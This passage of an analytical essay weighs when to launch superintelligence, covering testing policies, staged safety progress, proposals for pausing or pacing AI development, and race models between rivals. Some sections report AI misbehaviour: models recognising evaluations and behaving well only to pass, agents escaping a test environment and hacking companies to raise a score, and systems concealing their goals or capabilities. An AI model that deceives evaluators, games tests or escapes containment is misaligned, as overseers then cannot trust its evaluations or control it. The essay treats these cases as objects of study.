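In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Spreading disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector could correct this if the government knew how much harm each might do. A government with less information could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

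The model fits ordinary misuse of AI better than the launch of superintelligence. It assumes that time alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous, even if no sector has adopted it. People may well recognise some kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But ten years without launching superintelligence would not show that launching it was safe.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 3 each time. On average, full use in the first period loses 0.05. If people can stop, they should still use it everywhere at first, because they will learn whether it is harmful and can drop it if it is, for an expected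 total gain of 0.6. If they cannot stop, full use loses 0.1 on average over the two periods. It is then best to start with just under half of the possible uses and expand if no harm appears, for an expected gain of 0.1.

Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation and job losses, which society can survive and learn from. Learning by use does not help when the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. In that case, the evidence has to come from weaker systems, or from tests on the superintelligent system before anyone deploys it.

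### A policy in place of a date

The main models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume that safety work steadily lowers launch risk. A later part of the paper adds tests of how dangerous a system is. Launch risk starts at one of seven levels (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%), all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another 20% of its current level. The probability that the system fails a test equals its launch risk at that moment.

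The average risk is 50% at first and 40% by the first test. The estimate falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. After each result, people can launch the system or continue working on it. The best plan is now a policy that specifies what to do after every possible series of results, rather than a single launch date.

Suppose the system already exists, and safety work goes quickly for about 16 months and then lowers the risk by 5% a year for the next five years. Under the best policy that uses tests, a system that started with a 1% risk launches after 1.4 years on average, one that started at 50% after 4.9 years, and one that started at 99% after 8.9 years. Without tests, people would have to choose the same waiting time for every system, and the best is 3.9 years.

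The table compares results with and without tests in four of Bostrom's scenarios. The seven risk levels are today's, so in the last two rows safety work has lowered them before the system exists. The waits begin once the system exists.

| System exists | Yearly fall in risk after the early gains | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
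| Now | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Now | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing can shorten the wait and make the launch riskier. In the second row, people without tests wait 6.3 years in case the system is very dangerous. With tests, they can launch promising systems earlier, which saves two years but slightly raises the average risk. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome only a little, by 0.06% to 3.6% across his eight scenarios.

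He attributes this partly to the tests being rare and insensitive. The first scenario would have only about four tests in the first six years. The tests also cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A system with a 10% risk would pass ten tests in a row 35% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 11% of the time. Better tests would be worth more, and they could help researchers see what to work on next.

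Tests like these are far less useful on the impersonal view. Bostrom's policy allows launch risks of around 10 or 20% because it counts only people alive today. Binder's cutoff was 0.94% in his main example, and very few tests could confirm a risk that low. A system with a 1% risk would pass a hundred of Bostrom's tests in a row more than a third of the time, so even a perfect record would not show it was safe enough.

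### Tests that mislead

A dangerous system is always more likely than a safe one to fail Bostrom's tests, though the tests give only weak evidence. However, a misaligned system that recognised a test might behave well until people deployed it.

In the example with a launch risk of 2% or 40%, if a 40% system passes the test, people launch it after a year, which is worth 59 instead of 85. If more than about one dangerous system in ten passes, trusting the test is worse than ignoring it and finishing the five years of work. If every dangerous system passes, testing is worth 78, which is worse than launching immediately. False alarms do less damage, because even if every safe system failed, the plan would be no worse than waiting five years without a test.

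Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. If they are, a dangerous system with a one-in-ten chance of passing each time has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing three times in a row. But if one in ten dangerous systems can recognise every test, those systems will pass every time, so a hundred passes are hardly better evidence of safety than three.

Some models already notice when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a safety report, describes cases in which the model said it thought it was being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports similar awareness in the written reasoning of OpenAI's models. Its experiments suggest that models hide or distort information less often when they think they are being tested.

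These findings make a pass weaker evidence of safety, because we would expect good behaviour both from a safe model and from a dangerous one that had detected the test. They do not show that any particular model is dangerous, since a well-behaved model could also detect a test and act no differently. A failure is still informative, because a model behaving well only to pass would have avoided it. Such tests can therefore provide good reasons to delay a launch, but much weaker grounds for an early one.

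This makes waiting to learn less valuable, but not pointless. Most of the benefit in the worked example came from making the system safer, which does not depend on the test. Researchers could also use the time to develop tests that models cannot recognise, or ways of examining a model's internal workings directly. If neither the safety work nor the tests improved, waiting would bring only the harms of delay.

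### Values that nobody can change

A launch could also be irreversible without killing anyone if it led to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Past rulers died and their successors often held different values, but an AI system could keep the same goals indefinitely and enforce them everywhere. If such a system had enforced the prevailing opinions of 1700 ever since, slavery might still be legal in much of the world, and today's opinions may contain mistakes just as serious.

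In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reach existential security. It could then begin a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future would be best. Humanity would not have to settle every moral question, but it should be reasonably confident of its aims before doing anything that would permanently determine its future.

On the impersonal view, the time spent on reflection hardly matters. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years of reflection uses up only a millionth of its future. The danger during that time matters much more. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a century of reflection would need to make the future more than 10% better to be worth the risk. If only natural dangers remained, the risk over a century would be about 0.01%, and a tiny improvement would be enough. This is a good reason to put existential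 security first, as Ord does.

On a person-affecting view, a long reflection has almost no value, because hardly anyone alive today would survive even a century of it without the medicine that superintelligence might bring.

As with the survey of the valley, reflection is useful only if people can act on what they learn. Their values must also be likely to improve. Moral progress is not guaranteed, and a dictatorship that took power during the wait could lock in worse values than today's.

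It is also unclear whether the reflection has to come before superintelligence. An AI that kept the peace and left political questions open could make existential security easier to reach and help people think through difficult questions. In that case, launching first would protect the reflection. But people would have to be able to change course after the launch, which is harder to achieve than their survival alone. Anyone who doubts that developers could manage this should count lock-in as part of launch risk.

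### Waiting is irreversible too

Delay has permanent effects too, although the case for waiting rests on the idea that people can reverse a delay but not a launch. At today's rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause, and a safe launch in the sixth year would come too late to give them the option of a longer life. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, so irreversibility does not automatically favour delay.

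However, a year's delay means the deaths of fewer than one person in a hundred, most of them old, while a failed launch kills everyone. The worked example already accounts for this difference, because it subtracts one point for each year of delay, slightly more than the share of people who die. Waiting is still better in that example because safety work removes three-quarters of a large risk. If launch risk were known to be 2%, the same five years would reduce it by only 1.5 percentage points and lose five points, so launching now would be better.

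Bostrom warns that a ban on AI development intended to be brief could become permanent. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as a kind of existential catastrophe. On this view, waiting also carries existential risk.

In the example, if a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, waiting five years is better than launching now as long as the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 11%. If life under a permanent ban is worth half as much as a successful launch, the limit is 24%. These limits fall if safety work achieves less. If it only halved the launch risk, waiting would be worth 84.5 before counting any chance of a permanent ban, and a 6% chance of a ban as bad as extinction would make launching now better.

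Whether a permanent ban is comparable to extinction depends partly on what it forbids. If it forbids only superintelligence, human researchers might still reach technological maturity over several centuries, which would make the ban a very long delay rather than a permanent loss. The distinction would matter little to people alive today, since almost all of them would die before even an eighty-year ban ended.

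A ban also leaves people alive who can change their minds. It becomes permanent only if every later generation keeps it, if the institutions that enforce it become impossible to remove, or if some other catastrophe comes first. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of such a catastrophe is almost 10% over a century. That is a serious risk even for a ban that people would eventually lift, but it is much lower than the 40% risk of launching the more dangerous system in the example.

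## The stage at which a delay buys most safety

Most of the calculations so far assume that launch risk falls by the same proportion with each year of waiting. Bostrom instead expects researchers to learn far more about safety in the months after developers have a superintelligent system than in the months before, so a short pause at that point could improve safety more than years of delay earlier.

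### Before and after the system exists

During Phase 1, before developers have a system they could technically deploy, safety researchers study weaker systems, develop theories and devise methods that they hope will work on stronger ones. They do not yet know which algorithms the final system will use, which limits what they can test. Bostrom therefore assumes moderate progress in this phase.

He divides Phase 2, the pause between capability and launch, into four stages:

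- **2a** lasts for weeks or months. Progress is very rapid because researchers can finally examine the real system, look for failures while slowly raising its abilities, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall".
- **2b** lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, although researchers have already solved the easiest problems.
- **2c** lasts for several years, with progress back at roughly the Phase 1 rate.
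- **2d** continues indefinitely. Only fundamental research or entirely new designs can lower the risk further, so progress is very slow.

If researchers spend t1 years in a stage where the rate of safety progress is r1, t2 years in a stage where it is r2, and so on, launch risk is

p = p0·e^(−(r1·t1 + r2·t2 + …))

Suppose launch risk is 50% today and capability is five years away. The risk falls by 10% a year in Phase 1. After capability, it falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The lengths of the stages follow Bostrom's description, but the rates are illustrative. The table shows what six months of work achieves at different times.

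| Six months of work | Launch risk before and after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Just before capability | 31.1% to 29.5% | 1.6 |
| Just after capability | 29.5% to 14.0% | 15.6 |
| Starting 6 months after capability | 14.0% to 9.9% | 4.1 |
| Starting 15 months after capability | 8.3% to 7.9% | 0.4 |
| Starting 6¼ years after capability | 4.90% to 4.85% | 0.05 |

Research in the first six months after capability lowers the risk almost ten times as much as research in the last six months before it. At today's death rate, about 0.4% of the world's population dies in six months. Fifteen months after capability, another six months of research therefore saves only slightly more lives, on average, than are lost during the wait.

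Bostrom's basic model, which assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, gives a best pause of exactly 15 months in this example. This means waiting through both fast stages and launching as soon as progress slows, at a risk of 8.3%. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the best pause is 3.7 years. Bostrom ran eight scenarios of his own and also found that the best pause is often months or a few years.

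Diminishing returns also shorten the pause that the impersonal view recommends. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's condition for waiting gives a pause of about eight years in this example and a launch risk of 4.7%. If research had continued to lower the risk by 10% a year after capability, with no burst and no slowdown, the pause would have been about 33 years and the launch risk under 1%. Anyone who wants a pause of several decades therefore needs reason to think that safety research will not run out of tractable problems.

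The world may become more dangerous around the time of capability, because systems slightly weaker than superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or could provoke a major war. Bostrom considers this more likely than a sudden fall in death rates. But doubling the death rate during the pause only modestly shortens the pauses he finds best. In this example, the doubling makes no difference, because the fast stages are still worth waiting for.

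### Hurrying to capability

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests, as a possible practical lesson, that developers should move quickly towards capability and then be prepared to slow down before deployment.

The table shows the reason for slowing down, but there is also a reason to hurry, because the fastest safety research cannot begin until the system exists. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developing the capability would normally take five years, but for some levels of risk the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

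Suppose developers in the worked example could skip Phase 1 and have the system today. If they then paused for 15 months, they would launch at a risk of 14% instead of 8.3%, but five years sooner. In the basic model, people now alive could expect about 1,170 years of life instead of 1,100, so hurrying would be worthwhile.

This advantage depends on the model's exaggerated death rate. At 0.8% a year, skipping Phase 1 slightly lowers life expectancy, even if the best pause follows. On the impersonal view, skipping it lowers humanity's chance of success from 94% to 92%, because much slower research later has to replace five years of moderate progress. The case for pausing after capability is therefore much stronger than the case for rushing to reach it. Bostrom thinks small changes in the length of the pause probably matter more than equally small changes in the length of Phase 1.

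The writer Scott Alexander has defended a similar strategy, which he calls "plan C". The more careful AI companies would build dangerous systems as far ahead of their rivals as possible, then use their lead to make those systems safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who just want their own side to win, because both groups believe they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. His objection shows how easily someone could adopt the first half of the strategy and never carry out the second, though it does not show that the later pause would be useless. In the example, a company that skipped Phase 1 entirely and then launched without pausing would do so at a risk of 50%.

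### Reasons to value earlier time more

Bostrom assumes a burst of progress, but some researchers doubt that a year or two with an advanced system would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, writes that his group does not expect anyone to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the research. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

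If there were no burst, and risk in the worked example fell by 10% a year throughout, the best pause in the basic model would be 4.4 years instead of 15 months. Reaching capability sooner would then have no safety advantage. The best launch date would be 9.4 years from now whether developers spent most of that time before capability or after it.

A system can also do harm before anyone deploys it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI had not deployed these agents, and a far more capable system might have done irreparable damage in the same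 circumstances.

Suppose that half of the danger in the worked example comes as soon as the system exists, while developers are testing it or using it inside the company. A pause before deployment can then reduce only the other half. The first six months after capability are worth about five times as much as the last six months before it, instead of ten times. Skipping Phase 1 also stops being worthwhile in the basic model, because doing so lowers life expectancy from about 980 years to 950. But nine-tenths of the danger would have to come before deployment for the two six-month periods to be equally valuable.

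The plan also requires developers to know when their AI has reached the relevant level of capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that if his company had the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone at the company would know it. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or how capable it is.

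If there is a one-in-four chance that developers fail to notice when a system becomes capable and launch it without a pause, the average launch risk in the example rises from 8.3% to 13.6%. The real figure could be higher, because systems that conceal their abilities are likely to be more dangerous. In those cases, only safety work done before the system became capable would offer any protection.

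Some preparations take too long to fit into a pause. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and put into effect, legislators who start on it at the beginning of a 15-month pause will not finish in time. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI down in the near future, and similarly warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one.

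### Reasons to value it less

Much of today's technical research may be irrelevant to superintelligence. A method that controls a weak system may fail on one with a different design or much greater abilities, and a theory may rest on assumptions that do not hold for the real system. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei says years of building AI have made him sceptical of attempts to predict its behaviour from first principles, because neat arguments often prove wrong.

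Häggström answers that complications alone are not reassuring, and that Amodei should explain why the errors would favour humanity. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger because AI is unpredictable, but it does not help the case for early research. If theory predicts the behaviour of AI systems poorly, researchers need access to the real system to make much progress.

Whether hurrying makes sense could depend on how well early research carries over. If Phase 1 work lowered launch risk by only 2% a year in the worked example, skipping it would raise life expectancy even at the actual death rate. The five years spent on Phase 1 would reduce the risk after the fast stages only from 14% to 13%.

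Bostrom adds that an early pause could use up public patience. If people stopped AI development before there was anything dangerous to study and saw no benefit, they might refuse to stop again when a pause would be far more useful.

These arguments apply to different kinds of work. Laws, inspection methods and agreements between governments take years to prepare and do not depend much on the details of a particular system. Research on how a system represents its goals may depend almost entirely on those details. Someone can therefore consistently want governments to start preparing now and most of the delay to come after capability is reached.

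### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but they are not asking for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

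The letter therefore concerns preparation in Phase 1 for a delay that might come later, which could be valuable even though it delays nothing by itself. In the worked example, a 15-month pause after capability is reached lowers launch risk by 21 percentage points. Preparations that made such a pause 10 percentage points more likely would lower the average risk by about two percentage points. This is slightly more than the reduction from a guaranteed six-month delay just before capability is reached, with no pause afterwards.

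OpenAI endorsed the idea and said that the world may need to pace AI development at some point. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, supports laying the groundwork early because governments and companies may otherwise be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods. Leicht objects that nobody has settled what "pacing" means in practice, so its supporters can claim benefits that no actual policy would deliver. He still prefers pacing to a complete pause, and thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress only to resume it later in a worse position.

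### A waiting period for each new model

Amodei wants companies to slow down sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI abilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws to achieve this. They would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block the training or deployment of models whose abilities had advanced faster than their safety.

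His most specific proposal about timing is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company may still use the new model for safety and security work during those days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). It has also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

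Postponing pretraining adds a delay before the next model exists. The waiting period comes after, and resembles a short Phase 2 for every generation of models, since researchers can study each model before it speeds up work on its successor. If each new model brings a small burst of safety progress, the waiting period gives researchers time to benefit from it.

Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The group estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. Much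 of the progress still happens because other research continues in the meantime.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". He is comparing it with one company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months among US companies. A delay can use up much of a company's lead and still hardly change when the world faces a dangerous system.

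Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's own commitment is far too small. He supposes that the point of no return is six model generations away, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same.

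Häggström's figure measures how much later a catastrophe would come if the waits did nothing to prevent it. Their effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on how much each day of research lowers the risk. In the worked example, 84 days of research would lower launch risk by 2.4% of its level at the Phase 1 rate and by 41% at the rate just after capability. The 41% figure is plausible only if studying each model teaches researchers a lot about the final one, and if two weeks is long enough to learn it.

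In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this kind of work would be enough at any speed. He agrees that careful practice solves most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a short wait does little unless researchers also find better methods.

### Stopping before capability

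Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without falling behind.

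In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a single company pause first. It would stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment research and product work, and resume training if nobody else followed. Like Lifland's proposal, this would slow Phase 1. But moving people into alignment research might also make each month of Phase 1 more productive, which a delay alone does not do.

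Yudkowsky and Soares propose by far the longest delay. As Bostrom describes it, they want countries to agree to a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. They suggest that a team of people with genetically enhanced intelligence could help guide the eventual transition to superintelligence.

This delay would come entirely before the capability existed, so researchers would not have more advanced systems to learn from in the meantime. Its value therefore depends on how much progress they could make without such systems. If launch risk is 99% today and falls by 10% a year, a fifty-year ban would reduce it to 0.5%. If the ban slowed that decline to 1% a year, the risk would still be 60% after fifty years, and a 15-month pause once the system existed would lower it to 17%. Enhanced researchers might make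 faster progress, but they would need to reach adulthood first.

Bostrom worries about the deaths during such a long delay, and also that a ban could become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the second worry hard to understand. She compares it to refusing to put out the flames on a burning person in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about advanced AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

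## Rivals, leakage and delays that go wrong

If a company pauses for safety, a competitor may launch first. The models so far leave this out because they assume one decision-maker chooses the launch date. When several companies or governments choose separately, each may launch earlier than any of them would like, and a delay by one can make the eventual launch more dangerous.

### Launching at a loss

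A company with no rivals normally has reason to wait before making an irreversible decision with an uncertain outcome, as in the example of the dam. Companies with rivals can have reason to wait too. The financial economist Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites an earlier model in which two competitors both hold back while a technology is very uncertain, like marathon runners who pace each other before the final sprint. Tan argues that advanced AI is different. The winner may take nearly everything, which could leave little for whoever comes second, and a failed launch harms everyone, so holding back doesn't protect a company from a rival's mistakes.

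In Tan's model, either of two players can launch first and become the leader. The other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

leader = chance of success × leader's share of the prize − launch risk × loss from catastrophe − investment

follower = chance of success × follower's share of the prize − launch risk × loss from catastrophe

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If the winner takes the whole prize, leading is better than following whenever

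prize > investment / chance of success

however terrible a catastrophe would be. But a launch is worth more than nothing to the leader only if

prize > (investment + launch risk × loss from catastrophe) / chance of success

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Within it, players launch to avoid coming second, even though they expect a loss from launching.

Suppose launch risk is 20%, the investment is 10 and a catastrophe would cost each player 500. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but launching has a positive expected value for the leader only above 137.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize was worth 262.5. If a catastrophe cost each player 1,000 instead, the threshold for leading would stay at 12.5 but the leader's break-even point would rise to 262.5, so the suicide region between them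 would grow.

The pressure is greater if each player believes it is the more careful one. In the same example, someone who expects to launch at a 20% risk, and expects a rival to launch at 25%, would rather go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the loss a catastrophe would cause, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to race.

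### Whether both sides can wait

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case where neither side launches, on the grounds that the race has already begun, so each player takes the other's launch for granted. The table adds that case, assuming a prize of 100. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. If both try to launch, each is equally likely to be first.

| | B waits | B launches |
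|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| **A launches** | −30, −100 | −65, −65 |

A should try to launch first if it expects B to launch, and wait if it expects B to wait. If A is unsure, it should launch only if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that B will. That threshold rises to 79% if each player would lose 1,000 instead of 500 in a catastrophe. A larger catastrophe therefore discourages a launch, unless each side is sure that the other will go ahead.

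In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the example, a prize of 200 would create a prisoner's dilemma. A would gain 50 by launching while B waited, but both would lose 25 on average if both tried to launch. Which dilemma a government faces therefore depends on whether it thinks the prize outweighs its own share of the danger. The zeros in the table are also right only if waiting is harmless, which a person-affecting utilitarian would dispute.

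The players may not be equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that can either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly equal in capability. Between these extremes, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the other state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The paper concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. However, it assumes that pausing removes the risk completely, which favours that conclusion, and some of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

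These models also differ on the effect of a limited AI disaster. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race, because it would only make people expect a worse catastrophe, which cancels out in Tan's model. In the table, such a disaster could persuade both sides to wait if they trusted each other a little.

Tan would rather change the payoffs. In the example, promising the loser about 48% of the prize would remove the incentive to launch too early. So would making the leader liable for 1,000, twice each player's loss, if the launch failed. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post enough money to cover a global catastrophe, so liability suits smaller accidents better. A winner with a superintelligent AI might also be able to break its promise to share the prize. Racing would also be less tempting if winning were worth less than people suppose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the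 winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

### How far each side cuts safety

Rivals can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

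If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. At full enmity, this equals its lead, because choosing more safety would let the second team overtake it. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

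| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages depend on an invented scale that trades safety against capability, so they are not forecasts. They show that more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and that ignorance can make it safer.

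The finding about ignorance is weaker when luck affects who wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race that the less capable side sometimes wins. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. On average, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but to set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing side can see that it is about to lose.

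According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the side that is behind is willing to cut corners on safety when it is very hostile to the leader and fairly close behind. If it is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up.

Companies face similar incentives. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources makes the technology safer below that number and more dangerous above it. More hopefully, UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower should lead its competitors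 to slow down too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that people react more to their rivals than to the danger. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but each unsafe move made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the evidence is tentative. A setback affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so each developer has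 even less reason to be careful than the players did.

### When work moves to less careful developers

If careful developers pause and others continue, a less careful developer may build the first superintelligence. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire, and notes that the work could also continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries.

Whether a pause does more harm than good depends on how much riskier the rival developer is. Suppose a careful company could launch now at a 10% risk, or after a two-year pause at about 8%, and a rival would launch at 30%. The pause raises the overall risk if it gives the rival more than about a 9% chance of launching first. But if the careful company's own risk is 30% now and the rival's is 35%, the pause raises the overall risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is above 53%. The argument against pausing is therefore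 strongest for people who think their own side has nearly solved the safety problem.

Katja Grace, who defends slowing down, thinks that neither side may be close. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) argues that AI is unlike a traditional arms race because the ultimate winner may be the AI itself, in which case beating a careless rival achieves little. Her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), points out that people who fear a dangerous machine can try to prevent anyone from building it instead of building another one first.

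Rivals may also depend on the developers who pause. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If the developers of open-weight models would have made the same progress alone, leaders who paused would soon lose their lead, but if those developers were mostly learning from the leaders' models and methods, the pause would slow them down too.

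### A jump when the pause ends

A pause might stop companies from training larger models while chips and algorithms continue to improve. When it ended, developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once. If available computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have about 16 times as much after three years. Bostrom worries that AI would then advance explosively, before people had had the chance to get used to weaker systems.

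A pause increases the overall risk only if the jump that follows adds more risk than the pause removed. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, three years of research reduce it to 14.6%. A jump that added three percentage points would still leave the risk below 20%, but one that added six would raise it above that.

Defenders of a pause can reply that it could restrict chips and algorithms too, as the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would do. A shorter pause could end gradually, with a limit on the size of training runs that rises in stages. Fewer companies might also buy chips if they could not use them to train larger models, so computing power might grow more slowly.

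### Armies and inspectors

Governments may exempt national security from a pause. Bostrom fears this would push AI research into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. It would also give whoever controlled the military projects an advantage in a coup. A pause that covered military projects would avoid this danger, but a government would then have to restrain itself as well as private companies.

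But research could move into the military even if there were no pause. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states would increase the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. To be fair, a pause with a military exemption should therefore be compared with a race in which governments also want AI for their armies.

Enforcing a pause can also concentrate power, and how much depends on what officials have to watch. Inspecting a few enormous data centres requires no surveillance of ordinary people, but a dangerous system may not always need an enormous data centre. Suppose building one takes 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms reduce that number by two-thirds each year. Building the same system would take about 400 chips after five years and about two after ten. A long ban would eventually require control of small computers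 or of research on algorithms, and Bostrom warns that such a regime could become totalitarian. This objection has much less force against a pause of a year or two.

### Pauses that come too soon or never end

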